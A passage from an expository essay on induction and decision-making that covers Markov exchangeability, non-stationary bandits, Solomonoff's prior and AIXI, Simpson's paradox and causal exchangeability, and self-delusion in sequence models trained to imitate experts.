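| SSSSFFF | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |

All three records contain four successes, so an exchangeable agent with a uniform prior would predict 5/9, or 0.56, after each. Markov exchangeability requires equal probabilities only for the first two. The predictions in the last column come from a rule that Fortini and Petrone discuss, which applies Laplace's method separately to each current state. The first record ends in S. One of the three earlier successes was followed by another success, so adding one imaginary transition of each kind gives a prediction of (1+1)/(3+2).

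Diaconis and Freedman proved the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for Markov exchangeable processes. If such a process is certain to keep returning to its starting state, the agent must bet as if the outcomes came from a Markov chain with fixed but unknown transition probabilities. This condition is necessary. Suppose a pot, once infected, stays infected forever, so that every record is a run of successes followed by a run of failures. The transition counts then determine the whole record, so the symmetry never requires two different records to be equally probable. An agent certain that the infection will arrive with the fifth plant therefore satisfies the symmetry, but no mixture of Markov chains matches its beliefs.

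This result also follows from partial exchangeability. The agent groups its plants by whether the previous plant in the pot succeeded or failed. Fortini and Petrone report that these groups are partially exchangeable if and only if the outcomes are a mixture of Markov chains that keep returning to their states.

Markov exchangeability handles Schwarz's opening example. In the alternating record, heads followed all nine tails that came before the final toss, so the rule predicts heads with probability 10/11, or 0.91. After the irregular record, it predicts heads with probability 0.64. But Markov exchangeability fails on another of Schwarz's patterns, HHTHHTHHT and so on. Half of the heads precede another head, so the agent keeps predicting about 0.5 after every head, however long the pattern lasts. An agent that remembers the last two outcomes can learn this pattern. Longer patterns may need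 more memory, and each additional remembered outcome doubles the number of cases to learn about, so remembering ten outcomes gives 1,024 cases. If heads came up exactly on the prime-numbered tosses, no fixed length of memory would be enough.

### When rewards drift

Order also matters if the actions themselves become better or worse over time. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses one of several actions at each step and sees only the reward of the action it chose. Researchers usually call a bandit non-stationary if its reward distribution changes. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy show in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) that the same bandit can be both stationary and non-stationary by this definition. Suppose feed A always works with probability 0.8, while a fair coin toss each morning sets feed B's success rate to 0 or 1. B's rate then changes about every other day. But we can also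 describe B as succeeding independently each day with a constant probability of 0.5. Both descriptions give every possible record the same probability, so no data could favour either.

The ambiguity affects how researchers judge agents. One common measure, dynamic regret, compares the agent with an oracle that knows each day's success rates. The oracle uses B on B's good days and A on the others, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. No real agent can succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, so even a perfect agent's regret grows by an average of 0.1 a day indefinitely.

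De Finetti's approach avoids the problem because it refers only to outcomes. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, calls a bandit stationary if its reward vectors are exchangeable. A reward vector lists what every action would have earned on a given day, including actions the agent didn't take.

This definition is still slightly too strict. Suppose feeds A and B each succeed half the time. On odd days their outcomes are independent, and on even days they always match. Swapping an odd day with an even one changes the joint probability of the reward vectors, so the vectors aren't exchangeable. But the agent uses one feed a day and never sees how the other would have done, so its observations and earnings have the same probabilities as they would if the outcomes were always independent. The definition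 treats these two cases differently, even though no agent could detect or use the difference.

The 2023 definition therefore considers only rewards that an agent could collect. For any list of actions, the joint probability of their rewards must be the same no matter which distinct days the agent takes them on. Liu and colleagues prove that a bandit meets this condition if and only if no agent could distinguish it from one with exchangeable reward vectors.

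### How long information lasts

If a bandit isn't stationary, what the agent learns goes out of date, possibly faster for some actions than for others. Thompson sampling, a popular method for bandits, doesn't account for this. At each step the agent draws a plausible success rate for each action from its current beliefs, then takes the action with the highest draw.

Liu and colleagues give an example with two coins. The first pays a dollar with probability 0.99. The second either always pays a dollar or never pays, at even odds, and at each step it has a 99 per cent chance of being replaced by a new coin drawn at the same odds. Tossing the second coin reveals whether it pays, but that information is nearly always useless by the next step. The best agent never tosses it and earns 99 cents a step. Thompson sampling draws a success rate of 1 for the second coin at least 49.5 per cent of the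 time, tosses it each time, and earns at most 75 cents a step.

The loss grows with more coins. Suppose there are 500 coins like the second, but only one new coin in a hundred pays. Each has at least a 0.99 per cent chance of a draw of 1, so on more than 99 per cent of steps at least one of them gets a higher draw than the reliable coin. With enough such coins, Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents a step.

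Predictive sampling, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes what the agent draws:

1. The agent draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards from its beliefs.
2. It calculates the expected reward of each action now, supposing that this sequence is the true future.
3. It takes the action with the highest result.

If an action changes quickly, its future rewards give little information about its present reward, so the result of step 2 stays close to the action's average. For the second coin in the two-coin game, the result always lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so the agent never prefers that coin to the first. If an action changes slowly, the drawn future rewards are strong evidence about the present reward. The results then vary more from draw to draw, and the agent tries the action more often. In a stationary bandit with exchangeable rewards, an endless sequence of future rewards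 would reveal the reward distribution completely, so predictive sampling makes the same choices as Thompson sampling.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulations where each action's average reward drifts around a long-run level. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how long a departure from that level lasts, because an action's averages k steps apart have a correlation of γ^k. With γ at 0.99, the correlation takes 69 steps to fall by half, and with γ at 0.1 it falls by 90% in one step. In two-action problems with values of γ from 0.1 to 0.9, predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling over 1,000 steps for every combination they tried.

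The researchers also compared predictive sampling with three methods designed for changing rewards, which discount old rewards, use only a recent window, or restart at intervals. They also tested a version of Thompson sampling that assumed nothing changed. In one problem, the first action had a long-run level of 0.65 and a γ of 0.1, while the second had a level of 0.55 and a γ of 0.99. The second action was worse on average, but its good periods lasted long enough to exploit. Predictive sampling earned the most over 2,000 steps. In a run that the researchers examined closely, this version of Thompson sampling gradually stopped choosing the second action, while the three methods for changing rewards kept choosing it often whether or not it was doing well. Predictive sampling chose the second action less often than those three did, and chose it more often when the action's current average was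 high.

In these simulations, the predictive sampling agent knew the true value of γ for each action, along with the long-run levels and the amount of noise. The three methods designed for changing rewards also had advance information about how much or how often the rewards would change. A real agent would have to estimate these quantities. Predictive sampling can also fail to account for differences in how long information lasts. If an action's reward has no noise and changes only at fixed intervals, predictive sampling and Thompson sampling treat the action the same way on most steps, however long the intervals are.

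The agent in the drift simulations still relies on a symmetry. Individual rewards aren't exchangeable, but the law of drift stays the same over time, so shifting every date by the same number of days leaves the rewards' joint probability unchanged. This assumption is called stationarity, and Gaussian process models apply it to doses instead of time.

### Predicting without a symmetry

Every agent so far has assumed that something stays fixed, whether a success rate, a set of transition probabilities or a law of drift. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff made the strongest case for doing without such an assumption by proposing a prior that covers every pattern a computer can produce.

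The prior starts from a universal Turing machine U, an idealized computer that can run any program. Suppose someone feeds it random bits as its program. The prior probability M of a record x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, counting only the part the machine needs to produce x. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. On ordinary machines, short programs can print the alternating sequence, the HHT pattern and the prime-number pattern, so M gives all of them substantial weight without the agent having to list them. A reader raised Solomonoff's prior in a comment under Schwarz's post.

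If the true sequence is one that some program can print, there is a limit on how wrong the predictions can be in total. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the bound as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-M(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\bigr)\;\le\; K\ln 2,$$

where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. The proof is short. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the probability of every stretch of the sequence, so the predicted probabilities of the actual outcomes, multiplied together, can never fall below 2^(−K). The sum of their negative logarithms is therefore at most K ln 2, and 1−p is never larger than −ln p. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the errors add up to at most 69.3, however long the sequence continues. The agent can give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less on at most 100 trials, because each such trial at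 least halves the product.

A similar bound holds for random outcomes. If the true probabilities are computable, the expected sum of squared differences between predicted and true probabilities is at most K ln 2 plus a constant, where K is now the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The bound covers Markov chains and drifting rates as well as fixed rates, provided they are computable.

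The agent doesn't have to assume that nature is computable. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) considers a mixture of all computable predictors and measures loss by the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual outcome. On any sequence, computable or not, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a given predictor by at most −log w, where w is the predictor's initial weight. The mixture therefore predicts well whenever some computable method does.

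But no computable method can have this guarantee. Sterkenburg traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it against Carnap in 1963. If the universal predictor were computable, a programmer could write a program that runs it at each step and prints an outcome to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would never learn it. Real agents can only approximate Solomonoff's prior.

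### When the agent chooses what to observe

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method to an agent that acts. It puts a universal prior on all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but in general not those of the actions it avoids.

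They show how badly this can go using what they call a dogmatic prior, which combines two descriptions of the world. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent currently uses only seaweed feed. The first description is an ordinary universal mixture. The second behaves identically as long as the agent uses seaweed, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent tries anything else. The agent gives the second description 95 per cent of its belief. While it uses seaweed, both descriptions predict the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so no result can change the 95 per cent. The agent therefore expects a reward of at most 0.05 from trying kelp. If seaweed earns 0.1 and kelp would earn 0.9, the agent uses seaweed for ever, and its predictions about seaweed become as accurate as Solomonoff's theory guarantees.

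This prior still gives positive weight to every computable environment, and it corresponds to a universal machine that can run any program written for the ordinary machine once about five bits are added to the program. Those five bits add at most five to the number of trials on which an agent that only predicts can give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, but they can make an agent that acts permanently lose most of the available reward. An invariance theorem for prediction limits the effect of changing machines to a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that no such theorem is possible for AIXI.

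Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can trap any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI, if it mixes environments that respond to its actions and the weights are free to vary. An agent that cares only about the next reward is an exception, because it has no reason to fear later punishment. An agent whose planning horizon keeps growing will also come to act optimally if it considers only a class of environments in which it can always recover from a mistake. But that condition rules out permanent harm in advance, which is a strong assumption about actions the agent has never tried.

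Extra exploration also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one way to add it. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that explores more and whose average shortfall from optimal behaviour shrinks to zero whatever machine defines its prior. However, BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that permanently ruins its soil and then makes the best of what is left still meets the standard.

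### What the choice of language assumes

Solomonoff's prior has no symmetry under reordering, but it depends on the choice of machine, which is like a choice of programming language. Suppose all ten plants so far have thrived. In one language, a program for "every plant thrives" takes 20 bits, and one for "the first ten thrive and the rest die" takes 30. The agent favours the first by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. Both programs fit the ten outcomes perfectly, so these odds come entirely from the language. If another language swaps the lengths, the agent is just as confident that the eleventh plant will die. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) lists two well-known problems with the prior, which are this dependence on the machine and the fact that no program can compute it.

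The language therefore serves the same function as a symmetry judgment. An exchangeable agent assumes outright that trial numbers don't matter. An agent using the first language above presumes that the trials are alike unless the data justify a longer program, because a program needs extra bits to treat the eleventh trial differently. It also presumes that other differences between trials don't matter, with a strength that depends on how many bits the language needs to describe each difference.

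Defenders reply that the choice of machine matters less as the data grow, because agents with different machines come to agree. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to Putnam's problem, which is to use computable approximations, because these don't always converge. Even for the uncomputable prior, long-run agreement doesn't determine what to expect of the eleventh plant. An agent that avoids kelp also collects no data that could correct a language in which "anything but seaweed is fatal" is a short program.

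Attempts to use simplicity to single out the right language have run into problems. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) argues that the theory doesn't justify a preference for simple hypotheses, and that what looks like simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that computable methods can capture the pattern. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another. This required a stable set of weights, and Müller found that none exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that a short program can translate to and from some reference machine, but someone still has to choose the reference machine.

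## Past choices as evidence, other people's and the agent's own

An agent that avoids kelp can still learn about it from growers who use it. Suppose a neighbour's notebook shows that plants fed kelp thrived much more often than plants fed seaweed. But the neighbour checks each plant's roots before choosing a feed, saves the expensive kelp for the strongest plants, and doesn't record the condition of the roots. A kelp entry in the notebook is therefore also evidence that the plant had strong roots. If the agent gives kelp to a plant without checking its roots, that choice provides no evidence about them, and the plant may do no better than it would have on seaweed.

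A person's choice can depend on facts that they knew but the record leaves out, and a reader can infer those facts from the choice. A hidden fact that affects both the choice and the outcome is a confounder. If the agent chose without knowing the confounder, it learns nothing about the confounder from its own choice. Its next trial may then differ from the neighbour's trials in a way that affects the outcome, even if the notebook entry would look the same.

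### One table, two recommendations

*The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1981; first issued as a technical report in 1979) treats inference as a step from data on a set of cases to a statement about one further case. Its main example is a table of recoveries among 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment. The reader can imagine every count multiplied by 10,000 to set aside the problem of small samples.

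| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The treatment looks helpful overall but harmful for men and women separately. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises here because men recover more often than women with or without the treatment, and 30 of the 40 treated patients were men. Perhaps the doctor distrusted the treatment and was reluctant to give it to women, whose chances were already poor.

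Should a new patient of unknown sex receive the treatment? Lindley and Novick suggest judging the new patient exchangeable with the earlier ones of the same sex who had the same treatment. The chance of recovery with the treatment is then

$$0.6\,m + 0.2\,(1-m),$$

where m is the probability that the patient is a man. Among the treated patients in the table, m is 0.75, which gives the overall figure of 0.5. But nobody knows the new patient's sex, so it can't influence the decision to treat, and m is the same whichever way the decision goes. If half of all patients are men, the chance of recovery is 0.4 with the treatment and 0.5 without it. The treatment lowers the chance by ten percentage points whatever the value of m, so the patient is better off without it.

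The same numbers could instead describe plants. The treated cases become plants of a white variety, the untreated cases become plants of a black variety, "recovered" becomes a high yield, and "men" and "women" become tall and short plants. White plants have high yields less often than black ones among both tall and short plants, but more often overall. A grower should plant the white variety, because height is a result of the variety. A new white seed has a 75 per cent chance of growing tall, the same as the proportion of white plants in the table that did. Lindley and Novick judge the new plant exchangeable with earlier plants of its variety in both height and yield. The top row of the table then applies directly, and the predicted chance of a high yield is 0.5 for white and 0.4 for black.

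The plants only seem to violate the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. According to the principle, an agent that would prefer one action if some fact were true, and also if it were false, should prefer that action without knowing the fact. The grower never faces the two choices that the principle compares, because by the time anyone knows that a plant is tall, it is too late to choose its variety. The table also doesn't show how white plants would yield if someone made them grow tall.

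The same record can support different predictions for different new cases. In another of Lindley and Novick's examples, 16 of 20 people with a disease test positive, and so do 24 of 80 people without it. If a new person is exchangeable with these 100 in both disease and test result, their chance of having the disease after a positive test is 16 in 40, or 0.4. Someone from a city where the disease is rarer may be exchangeable with them only in how the test result depends on whether a person has the disease. If 5 per cent of people in that city have the disease, Bayes' rule gives a chance of about 0.12 after a positive test.

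Even after the patients' sex is recorded, a further division might reverse the result again. Lindley and Novick imagine that dividing the records by town and country as well shows that the treatment helps both men and women. Ronald Fisher made a similar argument about smoking in 1958, suggesting that a gene might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Other evidence has since shown that smoking does cause lung cancer, but a simple comparison of smokers with non-smokers couldn't have ruled out such a gene.

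### A headache and its comparison groups

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, considers someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take two aspirins. This person needs one probability distribution for how long the headache will last with the aspirins and another for how long it will last without them.

Other people's headaches can supply both if two conditions hold. The person must judge the durations in the aspirin group to be exchangeable with one another, and with the duration of their own headache if they were to take aspirin. The same two conditions must hold for the group without aspirin. Dawid calls this post-treatment exchangeability because it concerns outcomes after treatment. If the groups are large, the person can then use the durations observed in each.

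These judgments again depend on what the person knows. The symmetry may hold within the aspirin group but not extend to the person's own headache if it is unusually severe. In that case, only similarly severe headaches may be a fair comparison.

There can also be several suitable comparison groups. The person could use their own past headaches treated with aspirin instead of other people's. Dawid notes that this might give a different and arguably more relevant answer, and concludes that there is no "objective" distribution to find. Suppose aspirin ended the headache within an hour for 70 per cent of similar people, but for only 40 per cent of the person's own past headaches. Each figure is correct for its group. A hierarchical model, with people as the groups and headaches as the trials, could combine them, but this relies on the further judgment that people's rates are exchangeable.

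Researchers usually start with one set of people, some of whom then take aspirin, rather than with ready-made aspirin and no-aspirin groups. Dawid therefore defines a second condition, pre-treatment exchangeability. It holds if everyone's durations, including that of the person deciding, would be exchangeable if they all took aspirin, and would also be exchangeable if none of them did. Dawid also assumes no interference, meaning that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Vaccines can violate this assumption because they also protect people who haven't had them.

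Pre-treatment exchangeability doesn't guarantee post-treatment exchangeability. Suppose half of all headaches start in the evening and last five hours without aspirin and four with it. The other half start in the morning and last three hours without aspirin and two with it. Aspirin always shortens a headache by an hour, so the average would be three hours if everyone took it and four if nobody did. But suppose people take it for 80 per cent of evening headaches and only 20 per cent of morning ones. The average is then 3.6 hours with aspirin and 3.4 without, so aspirin appears to prolong headaches.

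The problem is that learning that someone took aspirin gives two pieces of information: they were the sort of case for which people choose aspirin, and they had the aspirin. Dawid separates these by giving each person an intended treatment T\* and an applied treatment T. The two always match in ordinary records, but we can imagine someone taking away the aspirin at the last moment. The missing condition is ignorability,

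$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp T^* \mid T,$$

which means that once we know the applied treatment, the intended one tells us nothing more about the outcome Y. In the headache example the condition fails, because people who intend to take aspirin would have longer headaches on average even if someone stopped them.

We can't test ignorability from the records, because no one took aspirin without having intended to. Random assignment gives a reason to accept it. If a coin decides who takes aspirin, the intended treatment depends only on the coin toss, which is unrelated to the time of day. In a large trial, about half of each group would then have evening headaches, and the averages would be close to the correct three and four hours.

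Lindley and Novick defend randomization similarly. They care about the judgment that the assignment is unconnected with anything else that affects the outcome, and a careful person could make such an assignment without a coin. The coin's advantage is that other people are likely to accept the judgment too. In a small trial, even a random assignment will put more cases of some relevant kind into one group, so they recommend balancing the known factors first.

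Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them comparable with the person deciding. Dawid's example is a trial that admits only men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches. The trial may show clearly that aspirin works for them and still be a poor guide for a woman of 20 with a severe headache.

### Two meanings of exchangeability

The word "exchangeability" has a different meaning in epidemiology. In de Finetti's sense, a set of trials is exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Epidemiologists call two groups exchangeable if they would have had the same distribution of outcomes had both received the same treatment, meaning there is no confounding.

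Exchangeability and comparability between treatments can each hold without the other. If we know nothing that distinguishes the 80 patients in advance, their complete records of sex, treatment and outcome are exchangeable in de Finetti's sense, yet the treated and untreated groups aren't comparable. Conversely, if a greenhouse's heating slowly fails while we choose each day's feed by coin toss, the feeds remain comparable but the order of the trials matters.

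Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020), in *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*, try to bring the two meanings together. They claim that de Finetti's concept is "entirely sufficient" for causal inference, without special notation for interventions or separate assumptions about independence. But they need a further symmetry, because exchangeability within the treated and untreated groups isn't enough.

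Suppose that a person's outcome is f(z, V), where z is 1 with treatment and 0 without, and V stands for everything else that matters, recorded or not. Person j received the treatment and person k didn't. The new symmetry requires that switching their treatments would leave the joint probability of the two outcomes unchanged:

$$P\bigl(f(1,V_j)=a,\ f(0,V_k)=b\bigr) = P\bigl(f(1,V_k)=a,\ f(0,V_j)=b\bigr).$$

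Both probabilities take into account that j received the treatment and k didn't. In a randomized trial, the symmetry follows in three steps:

1. The assignments carry no information about V, so we can ignore them.
2. Without the assignments, j and k are exchangeable, so we can swap them.
3. We can then put the assignments back, again because they carry no information about V.

Without randomization, the researcher has to assume the symmetry, and Saarela and colleagues show that this symmetry implies ignorability. The symmetry fails in the headache example. Someone who chose aspirin has an 80 per cent chance of an evening headache. With aspirin, the expected duration is 3.6 hours for that person but would be only 2.4 hours for someone who didn't choose it, so swapping the two people changes the probabilities.

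The claim of sufficiency is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the symmetry concerns outcomes under treatments that people didn't receive. Saarela and colleagues acknowledge that their function f is essentially identical to the potential outcomes they set out to avoid. They also say that causal conclusions from non-experimental data necessarily rely on prior information about causal mechanisms. They have expressed the absence of confounding as a symmetry, but the researcher still needs a reason to believe that the symmetry holds.

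### Whether the symmetry hides causal knowledge

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that the reason is always causal. In *Simpson's Paradox* (2011), he keeps Lindley and Novick's patient counts but replaces sex with blood pressure after treatment. If the drug works partly by changing blood pressure, the combined row of the table is the right one, as it was for the plants. The same counts again lead to opposite decisions, so the counts alone can't determine which decision is right. Lindley and Novick had declined to discuss causation, saying that it "does not seem to be well-defined". Pearl replies that exchangeability can't be better defined than the causal considerations people use to judge it.

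Pearl objects to one step in Lindley and Novick's argument. They treated sex and treatment as independent for the new patient because an unknown sex can't affect the decision. But the same is true of the patient's future blood pressure, which is also unknown. Treating blood pressure as independent of treatment would give recovery probabilities of 0.4 with the drug and 0.5 without, which is wrong in the blood-pressure version of the example. The two cases differ because the drug changes blood pressure but not sex.

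Pearl expresses this with the operator "do", which marks an intervention. P(man | treated) is the probability that a patient we see receiving the treatment is a man, which is 0.75 in the table. P(man | do(treat)) is the probability that a patient is a man if we impose the treatment, and it equals the proportion of men among all patients. The new patient isn't exchangeable with the treated group because the treatment is now chosen differently. Even a patient drawn at random from the original 80 wouldn't be exchangeable with them under the new way of choosing.

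The order of events can't replace this causal knowledge. Pearl notes that the combined row can be right even when the characteristic exists before the treatment. For example, one hidden factor might affect both the characteristic and the choice of treatment, while another affects both the characteristic and recovery. Separating patients by the characteristic would then create a misleading association between treatment and recovery that is absent from the combined row.

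Lindley and Novick conceded some of this, calling causality a useful guide to judging exchangeability and time order a useful guide to causality. They also held that exchangeability and causation are both judgments about the world rather than facts in it.

Dawid's version is more explicit. He adds a regime indicator F, which records whether someone imposed the treatment or it came about in the usual way. The simplest assumption that lets us use observed cases is

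$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp F \mid T,$$

meaning that the outcome of a given treatment has the same distribution either way. Dawid proves that this follows from ignorability, provided that imposing a treatment on someone who would have received it anyway makes no difference to the outcome.

In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) objects that nobody can write down the right conditions for F without already knowing what causes what. Suppose a treatment affects an outcome, and a hidden factor affects both. Now suppose instead that the outcome affects the hidden factor, and both affect the treatment. No two of the variables are independent in either case, so we can't tell the cases apart by patterns of independence. But imposing the treatment leaves the hidden factor unchanged in the first case and the outcome unchanged in the second. Pearl believes that people store such knowledge as a picture of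 which variables respond to which, and that a list of independence conditions is much harder to check.

An earlier exchange, *Discussion (Lindley (3))* (2000), contains a related argument that a set of variables allows too many possible decision problems for anyone to store separate probabilities for each. People must therefore derive the probabilities from something more compact, such as causal relationships. Pearl, in *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian*, also denies that more data will in general correct mistaken beliefs. For example, a million more of the headache records would still show 3.6 hours against 3.4.

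Defenders of the decision-theoretic approach can reply that its independence conditions state Dawid's causal assumptions in full. Dawid says that observational data can't justify the link between observed and imposed treatments, and that ignorability needs support from outside the data. The conditions cover only the actions that somebody is considering, whereas Pearl's diagrams allow an intervention on every variable. In the published version of *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2021) explicitly sets aside causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon's effect on the tides. Pearl adds that the approach can't determine whether a particular patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug.

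For an agent choosing a feed, these omissions matter little. It needs to know how plants will do if it uses kelp, and the regime condition states exactly what must be true for it to learn this from the neighbour's notebook. Pearl is right that the agent will usually judge the condition by asking why the neighbour chose kelp. But an agent that has often both watched others and acted itself can also find support for the condition by comparing the results, without relying on a causal story. Symmetries such as input–output contractibility describe what it would then be assuming.

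### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

The agent can make the same mistake about its own actions if it learned to act by predicting someone else's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from the items before it, trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. Nothing in a record before the expert's choice shows where the prize is.

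As a predictor, the model is perfect. It gives each box a probability of 0.5 of being the expert's choice, and once it sees the choice, it predicts the prize with certainty. Now suppose that the model has to choose. It imitates the expert by picking a box at random according to its own prediction, and then adds the pick to its record. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box picked. Bayes' rule gives

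$$P(\theta\mid a)=\frac{P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,P(a\mid\theta')},$$

which is 1 for θ = a, because the expert would have picked that box only if the prize was there. The model is therefore certain of finding the prize, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The error comes from the factor P(a | θ), which describes how an informed expert chooses. The model chose without knowing θ, so its pick has the same probability wherever the prize is. Treating the pick as an intervention removes the factor, and

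$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_{\theta}P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0=0.5.$$

After opening the box, the model can still learn from what it finds. Under Ortega and colleagues' rule, an agent learns from the effects of its actions but never from the fact that it took them.

Applying the rule requires knowing the causal order. If someone saw which box the model picked and then always hid the prize there, the pick really would guarantee the prize. The patient and plant examples differ in the same way, since the treatment doesn't change the patient's sex but the variety does change the plant's height.

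The delusion can also persist after bad results. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert facing a bandit with five actions. The best action gives a reward 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert takes the best action 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model imitates this expert, takes action 3, and gets no reward. The failure should divide by three the odds that action 3 is best rather than any one of the others. But if the model also counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1, or six. The odds therefore double, and the probability that action 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08.

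The researchers ran each version three times, for 20 rounds each time. When the model counted choices as evidence, it found the best action in one run, took the same wrong action 19 times and earned 5 rewards in another, and mostly took a different wrong action in the third. When it treated choices as interventions, it took the best action in at least four of the last five rounds of every run. If the expert always takes the best action, this corrected imitation is the same as Thompson sampling.

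The mistake does no harm if the model has the same information as the expert, because its choice then adds no information. It also matters little when observations soon reveal the hidden facts.

### Training on the model's own actions

More records of the expert won't fix the delusion, since the model already predicts them perfectly. Ortega and colleagues propose having the expert present during training. The model takes its own action, the expert shows what they would have done in the same situation, and the training rewards the model for giving the expert's action a high probability. The model's own action stays in the record, but because it wasn't based on the expert's knowledge, the model learns to predict the expert's next action without treating its own past choices as evidence.

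Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert here. If the model picks box 1 but the expert in the record opened box 2, the record doesn't contain what the model would have seen next. Switching to a record that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because in that record the prize was in box 1.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that the model can also correct itself without an expert, by training on its own actions and their real results. In the two-box game, the model's random picks find the prize half the time, so a model trained on those games learns that a pick has a 0.5 probability of finding the prize. The model doesn't know where the prize is, so the prize's location doesn't influence its pick, just as a patient's condition doesn't influence the coin flip in a randomized trial.

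Either the records must show who made each choice, or the expert's games must eventually be dropped from training. If the model trains on equal numbers of the expert's games and its own, without labels, it will learn a probability of 0.75, which is wrong for both the expert and the model. The records must also contain real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text goes back into its training data as though people had written it, further training will only confirm the model's biases. For example, a model that guesses who wrote a paper and then trains on that guess gets no new information about who wrote it.

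Douglas and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The code's settings for the first ten switches were the same in every game, and those for the last five were random. They trained a small model on games played by experts who knew the whole code. The model could learn the ten fixed settings, but it also learned that whenever somebody flips one of the last five switches, the new setting is right. After further training on its own games, with failures marked as failures, the error in its predictions that the lock would open fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

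The model's success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. Further training had removed the false confidence, but it couldn't supply the code. The experts' games were still valuable, because a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time.

Future choices can mislead a model in a similar way. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds every time always wins, starting with diamonds and later choosing hearts always loses, and starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows. Among players who choose at random, one in eight wins with three diamonds and one in four wins after starting with hearts. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with diamonds only a third of the time, as if a random player were going to make the remaining choices. But if the model started with diamonds,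 it would go on to choose two more and win, because every winner who started that way did so.

Training the model on its own winning games also corrects this. The odds of starting with diamonds double each round, so the chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to an optimal policy in any game with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of moves and a win-or-lose result. The proof requires that the model can see the full state and that the original players took every action at least occasionally. If none of them had ever started with diamonds, the model would never do so, however often it trained on its own games. When a model moved first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of this training raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win.

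## When observed cases can stand in for the agent's own experiments

An agent can learn about kelp from a neighbour's notebook if the distribution of results from kelp is the same whether the neighbour chose it or the agent imposes it. Dawid states this as an independence condition and says that support for it must come from outside the data. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) identify a symmetry that would justify such an assumption, as exchangeability justifies assuming an unknown success rate, but they conclude that an agent should usually reject the symmetry.

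The main example is a novelist deciding whether to write a romance or a science fiction book. The novelist has records of many other people's books, showing each book's genre, its first-year sales and the average sales of the writer's earlier books. Even if a causal discovery method, which uses patterns in data to infer which variables affect others, finds that genre affects sales, the novelist still has to decide whether writing a romance counts as the intervention in that causal model.

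The genre in the records is the bookseller's label for a finished book, and writers who set out to write a romance can get that label in very different ways. A writer with long experience of science fiction may write romance badly. At the extreme, someone could get the bookseller's software to file under romance a book that any reader would call science fiction, and the records would be a poor guide to how that book would sell.

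### Forecasts without a probability for the choice

Johnston and colleagues start from a decision model, which assumes much less than a causal model. A decision model consists of a set of options and, for each option α, a probability distribution P_α over everything the agent might observe. The novelist's model has one distribution for "try to write a romance" and another for "try to write science fiction".

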